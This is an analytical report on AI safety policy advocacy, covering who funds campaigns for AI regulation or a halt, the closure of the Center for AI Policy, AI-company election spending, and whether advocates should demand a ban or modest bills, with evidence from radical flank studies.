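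Advocates disagree more sharply about what should happen during the delay. The AI Futures Project wants to keep improving AI up to expert level, partly because it expects any agreement to weaken with time. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement is likely to fail, it makes sense to use advanced AI for as much safety research as possible before it does. Supporters of a full halt reply that governments could enforce a simple ban on training new models far more reliably than a limit that changes every year. Some would use the extra decades to make humans more intelligent, so that wiser people could work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that this would happen quickly or help as much as they hope.

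The two camps also want opposite rules for research, so a government could not adopt both. Plan A would make companies publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot unsafe practices. MIRI's treaty would make it illegal to publish or teach some of the same methods.

The AI Futures Project lists a longer shutdown among its alternatives to Plan A and has said that the shutdown might be better. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He defends the plan because he considers every alternative worse. Scher and colleagues regard a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, so many people at MIRI would probably find Plan A too weak as well.

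## Has philanthropic and company money kept policy demands modest?

A small number of donors provide much of the money for campaigns for an AI treaty or ban, and at least one of them has invested in a company those campaigns aim to restrain. Critics suspect that this money has kept the movement's demands modest, and public records support part of that suspicion. Funders have put far more into research than into lobbying, and the largest one has given generously to a group that wants regulation. But other donors, including an early investor in Anthropic, have funded groups that want AI development to stop.

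### Who pays for AI safety advocacy?

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. Because so few people decide what to fund, a preference most of them share can shape the whole field.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has made large grants to both the charitable and lobbying arms of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. It also funds a lot of research. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026 on its *Support us* page.

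The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Panels of outside evaluators score the applications, and Tallinn can adjust the results. SFF expected to distribute about $20 million from its 2024 round and $35 million from the 2025 one. About 86% of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. For 2026, SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million, some of it for climate change and animal welfare.

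A very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, allows the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to make grants as well as run its own campaigns. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* also records earlier grants to FLI of $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from SFF.

The table compares some of these grants with what each recipient wants. The SFF figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

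| Funder | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $22.7 million (October 2026) | Better public understanding of AI |
| Coefficient Giving | ARI | Large grants to both its arms | Stronger federal regulation |
| SFF | Center for AI Policy | $288,000 (2024) | Mandatory audits and a government power to block models |
| SFF | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1.62 million (2024), $772,000 (2025) | National security measures such as control of AI chips |
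| SFF | Encode | $50,000 (2024), $516,000 (2025) | Stronger state and federal regulation |
| SFF | AI Futures Project | $505,000 (2024), $2.04 million (2025) | An international deal to slow AI, which it published in 2026 |
| SFF | MIRI | $54,000 (2024), up to $1.61 million (2025) | A treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence |
| FLI | PauseAI | Enough to advertise four paid jobs (2025) | A global pause |

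Tallinn doesn't favor moderate groups in his funding. Between 2024 and 2025, SFF's award to MIRI grew about thirtyfold, while its award to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund fell by half. MIRI's increase was less secure than it looks, because $1.39 million of it was a promise to match other people's donations and only $215,000 did not depend on them.

That award also shows how much can depend on a few evaluators. SFF's main panel of six recommended $46,000 for MIRI, even though Nate Soares of MIRI sat on it. Nearly all the rest came from a separate panel of three that included Zvi Mowshowitz.

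PauseAI and ControlAI are missing from both of SFF's lists, but the lists cover most but not all grants and don't show who applied. SFF had given several small early grants to PauseAI US, which wants a global ban, but gave it nothing in the main 2024 round. This surprised its director, who appealed to the public for donations instead (Elmore 2024, *AMA*).

The groups that want a halt differ greatly in what they can spend. PauseAI UK has reported about three months of money left at its lowest level of spending. ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* argues that $50 million a year would give the group a real chance of winning an international ban within a few years, and that $500 million would improve the odds. ControlAI accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, according to a discussion under *Stop donating to AI safety research*.

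### Why did the Center for AI Policy close?

Critics of the funders most often cite the case of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which closed in 2025. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass a strong AI safety law. In May 2025, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its work in an appeal for money.

CAIP published a complete model bill in April 2024. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to hire private auditors. A small government office would check the audits and could block the AI's release if it was not satisfied. A company could not escape liability for a catastrophe by blaming a smaller business partner, and groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in damage could sue. Large data centers would have to know who their customers were, and wholesalers would have to report big sales of AI chips.

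CAIP wanted the government to be able to impose a pause but did not ask for one. Its bill was therefore stricter than any state law passed since, but far milder than MIRI's treaty. In June 2026, about a year after CAIP closed, Anthropic published a framework that similarly combined outside evaluators with a possible government power to block models.

CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP had ten employees and needed about $1.6 million a year, roughly a fourteenth of Epoch's October 2026 grant. Some donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call in 2024, but CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned it down, and so did MIRI.

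#### Green-Lowe's explanation

Green-Lowe blamed the funders' preference for research. In a series of posts, he estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He argued that researchers had already produced plenty of good proposals, but that hardly anyone was turning them into bills or persuading Congress to pass them.

Green-Lowe thought the funders' careers explained this. Using public biographies from five large funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with a background in academic-style research and 5 with political experience. The count depends on his judgment, since he treated a few internships as 15% of a political career. He also complained that the funders had no written system for scoring applications, so they could favor familiar work without noticing. One fund manager told him that no functional fund had formal criteria. Green-Lowe replied with examples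 from outside AI, including his years of scoring grants for homelessness services.

A former CAIP researcher estimated that about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year goes to direct advocacy. The estimate is very rough because many political grants are private, and the researcher thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

#### The funders' explanation

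Green-Lowe published the replies he received. Open Philanthropy wrote that it held CAIP's policy thinking "in high regard" but had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes". It did not find CAIP's lobbying record strong enough, and it concluded that a grant would not make enough difference to meet its "especially high bar" for lobbying groups. Longview wrote, "We think CAIP is doing good work," but said it knew of more promising AI policy projects than its donors could fund.

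A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried instead that CAIP blurred the line between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, and that it might give up honesty for political influence. Green-Lowe denied this and pointed to articles in which CAIP had written plainly about extinction. If the manager's view influenced the decision, CAIP lost the grant partly because it seemed too moderate.

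The former researcher accepted part of the funders' case. CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two early members left. People who knew the funders said these problems had mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the researcher came to give the problems more weight. A government relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested another possible reason. News outlets such as Politico had been linking AI safety groups to their wealthy donors, which made federal policy work riskier for well-known funders.

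CAIP's closure is good evidence that lobbying groups struggled to raise money, but weak evidence that funders disliked strict demands, because none of the replies objected to the model bill. MIRI, which wants much stricter policies than CAIP did, also declined to help, though it is not mainly a grantmaker and may have needed the money itself.

### Do funders choose groups with modest demands?

People who say that money has kept demands modest make at least three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that funders pick moderate groups, that groups soften their demands to get grants, and that funders' ties to AI companies bias their judgment.

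Coefficient's record gives the first claim some support, since ARI accepts regulated AI development and has received far more money from Coefficient than any prohibition group is known to have received. SFF's grants to MIRI and FLI's grant to PauseAI are evidence against the claim as applied to funders in general. A proper test would require seeing rejected applications, which funders don't publish, and comparing groups that were equally competent but wanted different things.

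Funders also have reasons for caution unrelated to protecting AI companies. American law limits how much lobbying an ordinary charity can do. A social welfare organization, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations and workplace giving programs cannot support such groups. Open Philanthropy mentioned the tax treatment in its reply to CAIP.

The tax rules help explain why research gets more money than lobbying. They can't explain why a funder would prefer one lobbying group to another, because they treat campaigns for disclosure and for a ban the same way. They also don't rule out lobbying grants, since ARI's lobbying arm received one.

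Funders might prefer moderates because they fear backlash. A clumsy campaign might turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, since Congress rarely repeals laws. A failed research paper usually just wastes money. CAIP's defenders answered that AI was becoming political anyway, so staying out would not keep it from becoming partisan. That is a fair point, but it is a better argument for funding skillful advocates than for funding any particular demand.

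Some funders doubt that the demands would work. One person at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that political advocacy as a whole seemed unpromising. A funder who thinks a global ban is impossible will naturally give to groups that ask for audits. Grant records don't show whether a funder has such doubts or wants to protect the industry, because both motives would lead to the same grants.

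### Do groups soften their demands to get grants?

There is much less evidence for the second claim. The best evidence would be a group dropping a demand after a funder objected, or drafts from before a grant that were bolder than what the group published afterward. No such case is publicly known.

In 2023, Leahy and Alfour accused people close to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies of playing down their support for a halt. They attributed this mostly to a wish for influence with companies and politicians, and grants played little part in their account. One reader asked whether most of the people accused believed that AI progress should stop, since if they didn't, they weren't hiding their views.

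The groups with known grants have mostly kept their positions. When PauseAI announced its funding from FLI, it said its goal was still a global pause, which is unsurprising because FLI had proposed a pause itself. PauseAI US is a better test, since it lost its expected support from SFF in 2024 and still campaigns for a global treaty. CAIP did soften its model bill in April 2025, giving private auditors a larger role and officials a smaller one. Green-Lowe described the new version as friendlier to Republicans, who had just taken control of Congress, so the motive seems more political than financial.

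These examples come only from groups that exist. People with radical ideas who expect rejection may never start an organization or apply for a grant, so they would not appear in the records. Funders could test this by inviting applications for stricter proposals and counting the credible ones.

### Do ties to AI companies bias the funders?

The ties themselves are well documented. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, helped lead Open Philanthropy before he joined the company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*. The same page roughly estimates that his stake is now worth $2 billion to $6 billion. If that estimate is close, a law that sharply slowed Anthropic could cost him more than he has given to AI safety.

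One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that funders with money in AI companies avoid groups that might slow the industry. This could happen without dishonesty if funders hired people who sincerely trust the companies and therefore see critics as unreasonable. Open Philanthropy warned of a general version of this problem in 2016, saying its approach could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". Green-Lowe thought this had now happened in AI safety, though he expected Open Philanthropy to reply that its network had since become larger and more varied.

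But the existence of a company tie does not show that it changed anyone's decision, and such ties do not always make people moderate. The same reader was unsure that such ties explained CAIP's troubles and praised Tallinn for funding groups that want to slow AI. Karnofsky said in 2023 that he would choose an immediate pause, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, calls for one now.

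They don't show that ties have no effect, particularly at Coefficient, which gives far more than Tallinn does. It would help to know whether a funder's grants changed after its donors or staff acquired a stake in a company, and how funders with and without such ties would judge the same applications.

### What has company money done in elections?

In 2026, AI companies and their investors began spending sums on politics that were much larger than most safety grants. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety rules, and announced another $20 million on 21 July (Anthropic, 2026). The $40 million total is more than SFF planned to give to all causes in its 2025 round.

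Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, who is also ARI's president, founded Public First Action in November 2025. The group is linked to three super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, and reports that critics suggest Anthropic is promoting policies that would benefit itself.

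Anthropic says both of its gifts can fund only public education and policy work, not efforts to influence elections. But a group that receives money for policy work can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that favors AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Anthropic's employees can each give up to $5,000 a year to a separate committee that donates directly to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

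Opponents of stricter AI regulation have more money. Leading the Future is a super PAC that wants lighter regulation and faster AI development. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). All of the $25 million that the main committee raised in the first quarter came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. At the end of June the committee still had about $31 million, while the three super PACs linked to Public First Action had $1.8 million between them.

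| | Leading the Future | Public First Action's network |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Technology executives and investors | Anthropic |
| Candidates or races backed by summer 2026 | 28 candidates | 11 races |
| Primary results | 25 won, 1 lost, 2 still to come | All won except Alex Bores |

The results come from *What AI companies want*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. They make both networks look powerful, but a group can get a high success rate by backing likely winners. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

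Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district after Leading the Future opposed him. The act had ended up as little more than a disclosure law. Nobody knows how much the spending contributed to his defeat, but other legislators could easily conclude that sponsoring even a modest safety law will draw well-funded opposition. If so, the industry's money may do more to keep bills weak than any safety funder's caution, since it affects the people who vote on them.

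It is harder to say whether Anthropic's money makes its allies more timid. After both donations, Carson criticized the FRONTIER Act for leaving too much to companies' own judgment. Bores, whom Public First Action had supported, attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October, though by then he had lost his primary and had less to lose. Both criticisms suggest independence, but a stronger test would be whether the network keeps backing a candidate who, before the vote, campaigns for rules that Anthropic opposes.

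Groups that protest against AI companies also have to worry about money from those companies' rivals. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, considers what would happen if an anonymous donor wanted the group to target Anthropic but not OpenAI. He says the board must approve anonymous gifts, insist that they come without conditions, and return the money if the donor tries to influence strategy. These rules are a sensible defense against donors who give orders, but they would do less to stop a group with three months of money left from adjusting to what it guesses its donors want.

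## Should advocates ask for what they think is needed or for what can pass?

Even advocates with no donors to please must decide how much to ask for. Someone who thinks only a halt to frontier AI would prevent a catastrophe can campaign for a halt, which legislators will probably refuse, or for a smaller measure that they might pass. People on both sides often treat four separate arguments as one: those about honesty, complacency, the effect of a first law on later ones, and credibility. Each depends on its own premise, so a person can accept one and reject the others. Most of the practical disagreement is about how much good a modest law would do and how much seeking it would change the chance of a stronger one.

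### Two readings of the SB 1047 veto

Nate Soares of MIRI advised people drafting California's SB 1047 to say openly that AI threatens human extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. They chose a milder approach, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares recalls that a friend who had helped write the bill took the veto as proof that Soares's advice was wrong. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law.

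Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance had warned that it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Soares concluded that politicians had never seen the bill as a response to a threat of extinction. He didn't blame them, because he thought people who believed everyone might die would be unlikely to ask for annual safety reports.

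The bill required reports and also restricted dangerous releases. Three months after Soares published his essay, Newsom signed the weaker SB 53, which also supports the friend's view. But the signing shows only what could pass, and Soares complains that such weak laws don't address the main danger. He admits that the veto fitted his friend's view as well as his own.

### Does asking for less mislead people?

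In 2023, Leahy and Alfour described the reasoning they kept hearing from other safety advocates. These advocates said that stopping progress toward AGI would be best but was infeasible, so they would push for something feasible. They thought an extreme belief would make others take them less seriously, so they would be "tactical" about what they said while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour still called this lying. They defined lying to include hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false. The false belief here was that most safety experts saw an acceptable way for companies to continue. Leahy and Alfour expected honesty to work better in the long run, but they thought advocates should be honest even if it made a catastrophe more likely.

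One reader of the essay replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and that this is dishonest only if they misstate what they want. In the same way, an advocate can support outside audits while believing that a wiser society would stop building frontier AI.

The analogy seems right, and it shows that the honesty argument applies only when advocates believe something stronger than they say and their audience is likely to draw the wrong conclusion. Supporting a modest bill doesn't by itself meet those conditions, but calling the bill adequate does if the advocate thinks otherwise. Some advocates also have no stronger belief to hide. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% may still think that many ways of forcing a halt would make things worse.

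People can also mislead by answering a question about their worst fear with a milder one. Another reader gave the example of a Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator quoted Sam Altman's earlier view that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticizes AI companies, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". That phrase includes extinction, but a senator could easily have taken it to mean something much less serious.

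The remedy is to say both that a bill is worth passing and that it isn't enough. Amodei did this in June 2026, but only after California and New York had passed the disclosure laws he was calling insufficient. Admitting that a bill falls short is most useful to legislators before they vote, but it is also riskiest then, because opponents can quote the admission as proof that the bill is a step toward something harsher.

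Alfour has since argued for a broader duty. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he urges policy groups to make sure their staff mention extinction whenever they talk to politicians. In a discussion below the essay, he also says the UK AI Security Institute was wrong to leave extinction out of a report on AI trends if its staff care mainly about that risk. This goes beyond a duty not to mislead, because readers of a report on measured trends would not normally assume that it covers everything its writers fear.

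### Does a weak law make the problem look solved?

An advocate can be completely honest and still help pass a law that people mistake for a solution. The complacency argument assumes that people judge a danger partly by the size of the remedy and stop pressing for more once some remedy is in place.

MIRI (2024) made a version of this argument when explaining its communications strategy. It expected that most legislation meant to keep humanity alive would be "ground down into ineffective compromises". It thought legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. If MIRI is right, an advocate who spends a meeting on disclosure rules may waste a rare chance to explain the danger.

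Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, thinks most politicians have never heard the case. He divides the work into getting their attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act, and he says persuasion is the easiest step because people already want to stay alive. He thinks advocates should wait to discuss compromise until they know that all politicians have been informed, for instance because those politicians have publicly supported a campaign. That could take years, and legislators would keep voting on AI bills in the meantime.

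There is little evidence so far for the complacency argument. Within a year of SB 53, members of Congress had introduced both the FRONTIER Act and a bill to ban superintelligence, so disclosure laws did not end the demand for stronger ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the attack on Hugging Face would have drawn attention to AI whatever California had done.

The risk of complacency probably depends on the kind of law. A government certificate reassures the public that somebody has checked a model, which is dangerous if the check is unreliable. A duty to report incidents can instead make the public less complacent by revealing problems. People who worry about complacency therefore have more reason to oppose a weak approval system than a weak disclosure law.

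### Does a first law block the next one or make it easier?

Anthropic backed disclosure laws partly to gather evidence for better rules later. Amodei groups these laws with export controls on chips and data on how AI affects jobs, as measures meant to keep options open or prepare governments to act quickly.

This is a ratchet argument, in which each law makes a stronger one easier to pass. It depends on warning signs appearing early enough and on legislators responding by tightening the rules.

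Amodei's own position shows that advocates who start with modest requests can later ask for more, and can also retreat. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that it was most constructive to "advocate for limited rules" while learning whether the evidence justified stronger ones. He worried that regulation could destroy economic value, backfire, or coerce people who doubted the risks and might be right. Five months later he asked for a government power to block dangerous models, but Anthropic's October draft bill contained a much narrower version of that power.

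According to the lock-in argument, a first law makes the next one harder to pass. For example, a federal law might stop states from going further. Companies that have paid to comply with one set of rules might fight to keep them. Legislators might also feel they have dealt with AI and turn to other subjects, in which case lock-in and complacency overlap.

The legal risk of lock-in depends more on how a law is drafted than on how modest it is. Amodei's November principles would let states exceed the federal rules, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei also presents his five elements as the least an effective law should contain. A bill written that way would remove much of the legal risk. The political risk would remain, because a bill cannot oblige a later Congress to return to the subject.

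MIRI supported the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which it considered only a first step, on the same premise that small laws can lead to larger ones. The two camps disagree about which small laws do so and how much time is left, but they do not divide neatly over the premise itself.

### Do extreme demands cost advocates a hearing?

According to the credibility argument, people who make extreme claims lose the trust they need to achieve anything. Amodei made this argument in January 2026. He wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought this made a backlash inevitable. In his account, the subject became politically polarized, and by 2025 enthusiasm for AI was driving many government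 decisions even though the real danger was closer.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz rejects Amodei's idea that outspoken pessimists caused the backlash. Company lobbying and fear of falling behind China are among the other plausible causes, and both would have existed even if every safety advocate had spoken mildly. Amodei could still be partly right, but the timing of the backlash alone doesn't show it.

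Soares would accept some of Amodei's complaint. When he calls other advocates cowardly, he is criticizing the content of what they say, and he agrees that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. A drastic demand can also be made calmly. Barrett reports that Representative Casar, presenting the bill to ban superintelligence, said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Amodei and Soares still disagree about whether advocates should have been asking for drastic action at all.

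#### The evidence that blunt talk works

As evidence that people will listen, Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping people out in as little as three years.

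Soares also counted responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one was too busy. Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities they wrote to answered and that most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but at the time none would endorse it in public. This supports both sides, since it suggests that politicians can take the argument seriously and still see a risk in being associated with it.

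Alfour says experts warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation. But in little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. ControlAI also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one of them on a possible international moratorium.

A critic commenting on Alfour's essay counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, or about 5% of the chamber's 650. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Another reader thought that getting legislators to sign a statement might take only attention and information, but that they must be truly convinced to pass a law that costs companies a lot of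 money. ControlAI's results are good evidence that legislators will still engage with advocates who speak bluntly, but much weaker evidence that bluntness can win a vote.

#### The moderate's case

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, calls himself a moderate. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he says he looks for safety measures that AI companies could adopt on a small budget, and for ways to get them to increase that budget a little. The company staff he talks to know the subject well, so they notice when an argument is weak. He also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them.

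People who campaign for radical change mostly address politicians and members of the public who know less about AI, and have to work to hold their attention. Shlegeris thinks this makes many campaigners careless. He concedes that moderates can become too friendly to the companies, and says the advantages he describes are not strong reasons to believe moderates have the right overall strategy.

Yudkowsky replied that wanting to sound reasonable distorts judgment too. He thought moderates had settled on their forecasts about AI because their friends found them agreeable, and that outsiders had seen the mistake at the time. Another reader pointed out that moderate beliefs are different from moderate methods. Someone can expect a catastrophe and still decide that improving a company's monitoring is the most useful thing they can do.

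The credibility argument therefore applies only to listeners who would have agreed to a small request but will refuse it after hearing a large one. That may well be true of a company manager deciding whether to trust an outside researcher, but it is less obviously true of a legislator, who hears exaggerated demands every day.

MIRI accepts that its bluntness may lose it invitations in the short term, but it thinks a reputation for straight talk is worth more. It also notes that many other organizations already take the pragmatic approach, though it says many of their staff agree with MIRI in private. The presence of these pragmatic groups would be a weaker reason for MIRI to be blunt if more groups began to speak as it does.

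### A worked comparison

Some invented numbers can show how these arguments combine. Suppose a modest bill has a 50% chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, while a ban has a 5% chance of passing and would cut the risk by 30 points. Advocates who seek only the ban would reduce the risk by 1.5 points on average (5% of 30).

If they also seek the modest bill, they gain 50% of 2, or 1 point. But seeking the bill may change the ban's chance, so multiply that chance by *k*. If *k* is 1, the bill has no effect on the ban. If *k* is 0.5, seeking the bill halves the ban's chance, and if *k* is above 1, it helps. The expected reduction is then 1 + 1.5*k* points, so the modest bill is worth seeking if

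1 + 1.5*k* > 1.5, which means *k* > 1/3.

On these numbers, the bill is worth seeking unless it reduces the ban's chance by at least two-thirds. But if the bill would cut the risk by only half a point, it adds 0.25 points, and *k* must exceed 5/6. The bill would then not be worth seeking if it reduced the ban's chance by a fifth. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Risk reduction from the modest bill | Chance of the ban if advocates seek only the ban | The modest bill is worth seeking if |
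|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | *k* is above 1/3 |
| 0.5 points | 5% | *k* is above 5/6 |
| None | 5% | *k* is above 1 |
| 2 points | 10% | *k* is above 2/3 |
| 2 points | 1% | Always |

The calculation includes the bill's benefit even if the ban also passes and makes the bill unnecessary. This matters little here because correcting it would change the result by at most 0.05 points if *k* is 1 or less and the two votes are independent.

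Complacency and lock-in are reasons to think *k* is below 1, while the ratchet argument is a reason to think it is above 1. Honesty is harder to express in terms of *k*, because someone who regards candor as a duty will not trade it for a lower risk. But hiding the case for a ban would presumably also reduce *k*, because legislators would not hear why they might need one.

People who agree that a ban would help differ mainly over the modest bill's benefit and over *k*. Few of them expect a ban to pass soon. MIRI believes that only a worldwide halt will prevent extinction, so it would put the modest bill's direct benefit near zero. It should therefore support the bill only if *k* is above 1, meaning that the bill makes a halt more likely. MIRI gave this kind of reason for backing the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A reform critic who thinks audits could prevent some disasters has a reason to support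 them even if *k* is somewhat below 1. Amodei would reject the premise that a ban would help, because he thinks a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and so might not reduce the risk.

Advocates also have limited time. In the first version of the example, raising the ban's chance of passing by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.3 points, while doing the same for the bill lowers it by 0.02. To reduce risk as much as an hour spent on the ban, an hour spent on the bill has to raise its chance of passing 15 times as much. That is possible, because a single meeting can sometimes save a clause in a bill that legislators are already negotiating but is unlikely to bring about a ban.

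### Can advocates ask for both?

Several groups, including PauseAI US, already ask for both what they think is needed and what can pass. MIRI campaigns for a shutdown but also asks governments and AI companies for an "off-switch", meaning plans, international controls on computing power and working procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they later decided to.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* rejects this framing as counterproductive. Tegmark's division also has no obvious place for someone who would prefer a halt but works on improving audits.

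The off-switch is a good choice for a group that wants both. The group can support it honestly, without saying that today's safeguards are adequate. A halt would need the same controls, so building them should raise *k*. People who are unsure about the danger can support it too, because it commits nobody to stopping. It also resembles the measures Amodei says he favored because they kept options open, although he and MIRI disagree about whether to use such a switch now. A federal law that approved models on weak evidence and displaced stricter state laws would do badly on all these points.

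Asking for both has another possible drawback, which the worked example left out. Demanding a ban might reduce the modest bill's chance of passing, as in the credibility argument. If that chance is multiplied by *m*, seeking both reduces the risk by *m* + 1.5*k* points. If each demand lowers the other's chance by a fifth, the total is 2 points, which is more than the 1.5 points from seeking only the ban or the 1 point from seeking only the bill (assuming a ban that nobody asks for has no chance). But if each demand halves the other's chance, the total falls to 1.25 points, and advocates would do better to seek only the ban.

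Dividing the work between organizations might reduce this interference. A legislator can hear about extinction risk from one group and get help wording an audit rule from another. Shlegeris says he differs from the radicals partly because they specialize in different work, and that he is excited about many of their projects. MIRI also leaves protests to other groups and is glad they organize them.

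This arrangement works only if the moderates don't undermine the people asking for more, which Leahy and Alfour accused them of doing in 2023. A group can lobby for a modest bill without describing a halt as extreme, and it can say no if a legislator asks whether the bill would be enough.

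## Do stronger demands help or hurt weaker measures?

Nobody has measured how a campaign to ban superintelligence changes the odds of passing a modest AI bill. Sociologists have studied the same problem in older movements. They call it the radical flank effect, the rise or fall in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radical wing. In experiments on climate and animal rights campaigns, radical tactics helped moderate groups slightly, while radical demands made little difference. Legislators and companies moved toward stronger AI rules in 2026, but that summer's cyberattacks and warnings from company insiders explain the timing better than pressure from prohibition advocates does.

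### Evidence from other movements

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term, studied donations between 1952 and 1970 to seven civil rights organizations, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income rose, which suggests that militant activists did not turn white donors against the whole movement. Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) reports that the movement's income in the early 1960s was five to seven times its earlier level, and that moderate groups received the larger share of the new money.

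Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that Haines had to estimate 46% of the income data or leave it blank. The timing also fits other explanations. Donors may have given more because they saw police attack peaceful marchers, without comparing moderates to radicals. Haines's work is good evidence that militancy did not ruin the moderates financially, but weaker evidence that it increased their income.

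Experiments can separate the two explanations. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two, with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about an activist group, whose tactics and demands varied between participants, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted to end fossil fuel use either over 15 years or within one year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group afterward.

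| First group's tactics | First group had a moderate demand | First group had a radical demand |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful marches and teach-ins | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Property damage and stone-throwing | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about four points, or a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). The animal rights experiment produced an effect of the same size. Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The tactics seem to have worked through contrast, since participants thought the moderate group was less extreme after reading about stone-throwers.

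In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the radical group itself by about one point, and demanding an end to all use of animals for food lowered it by about two. Simpson and colleagues caution that participants read about the two groups one right after the other, which makes a contrast more likely than in ordinary life.

In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week of protests in November 2022 in which the group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

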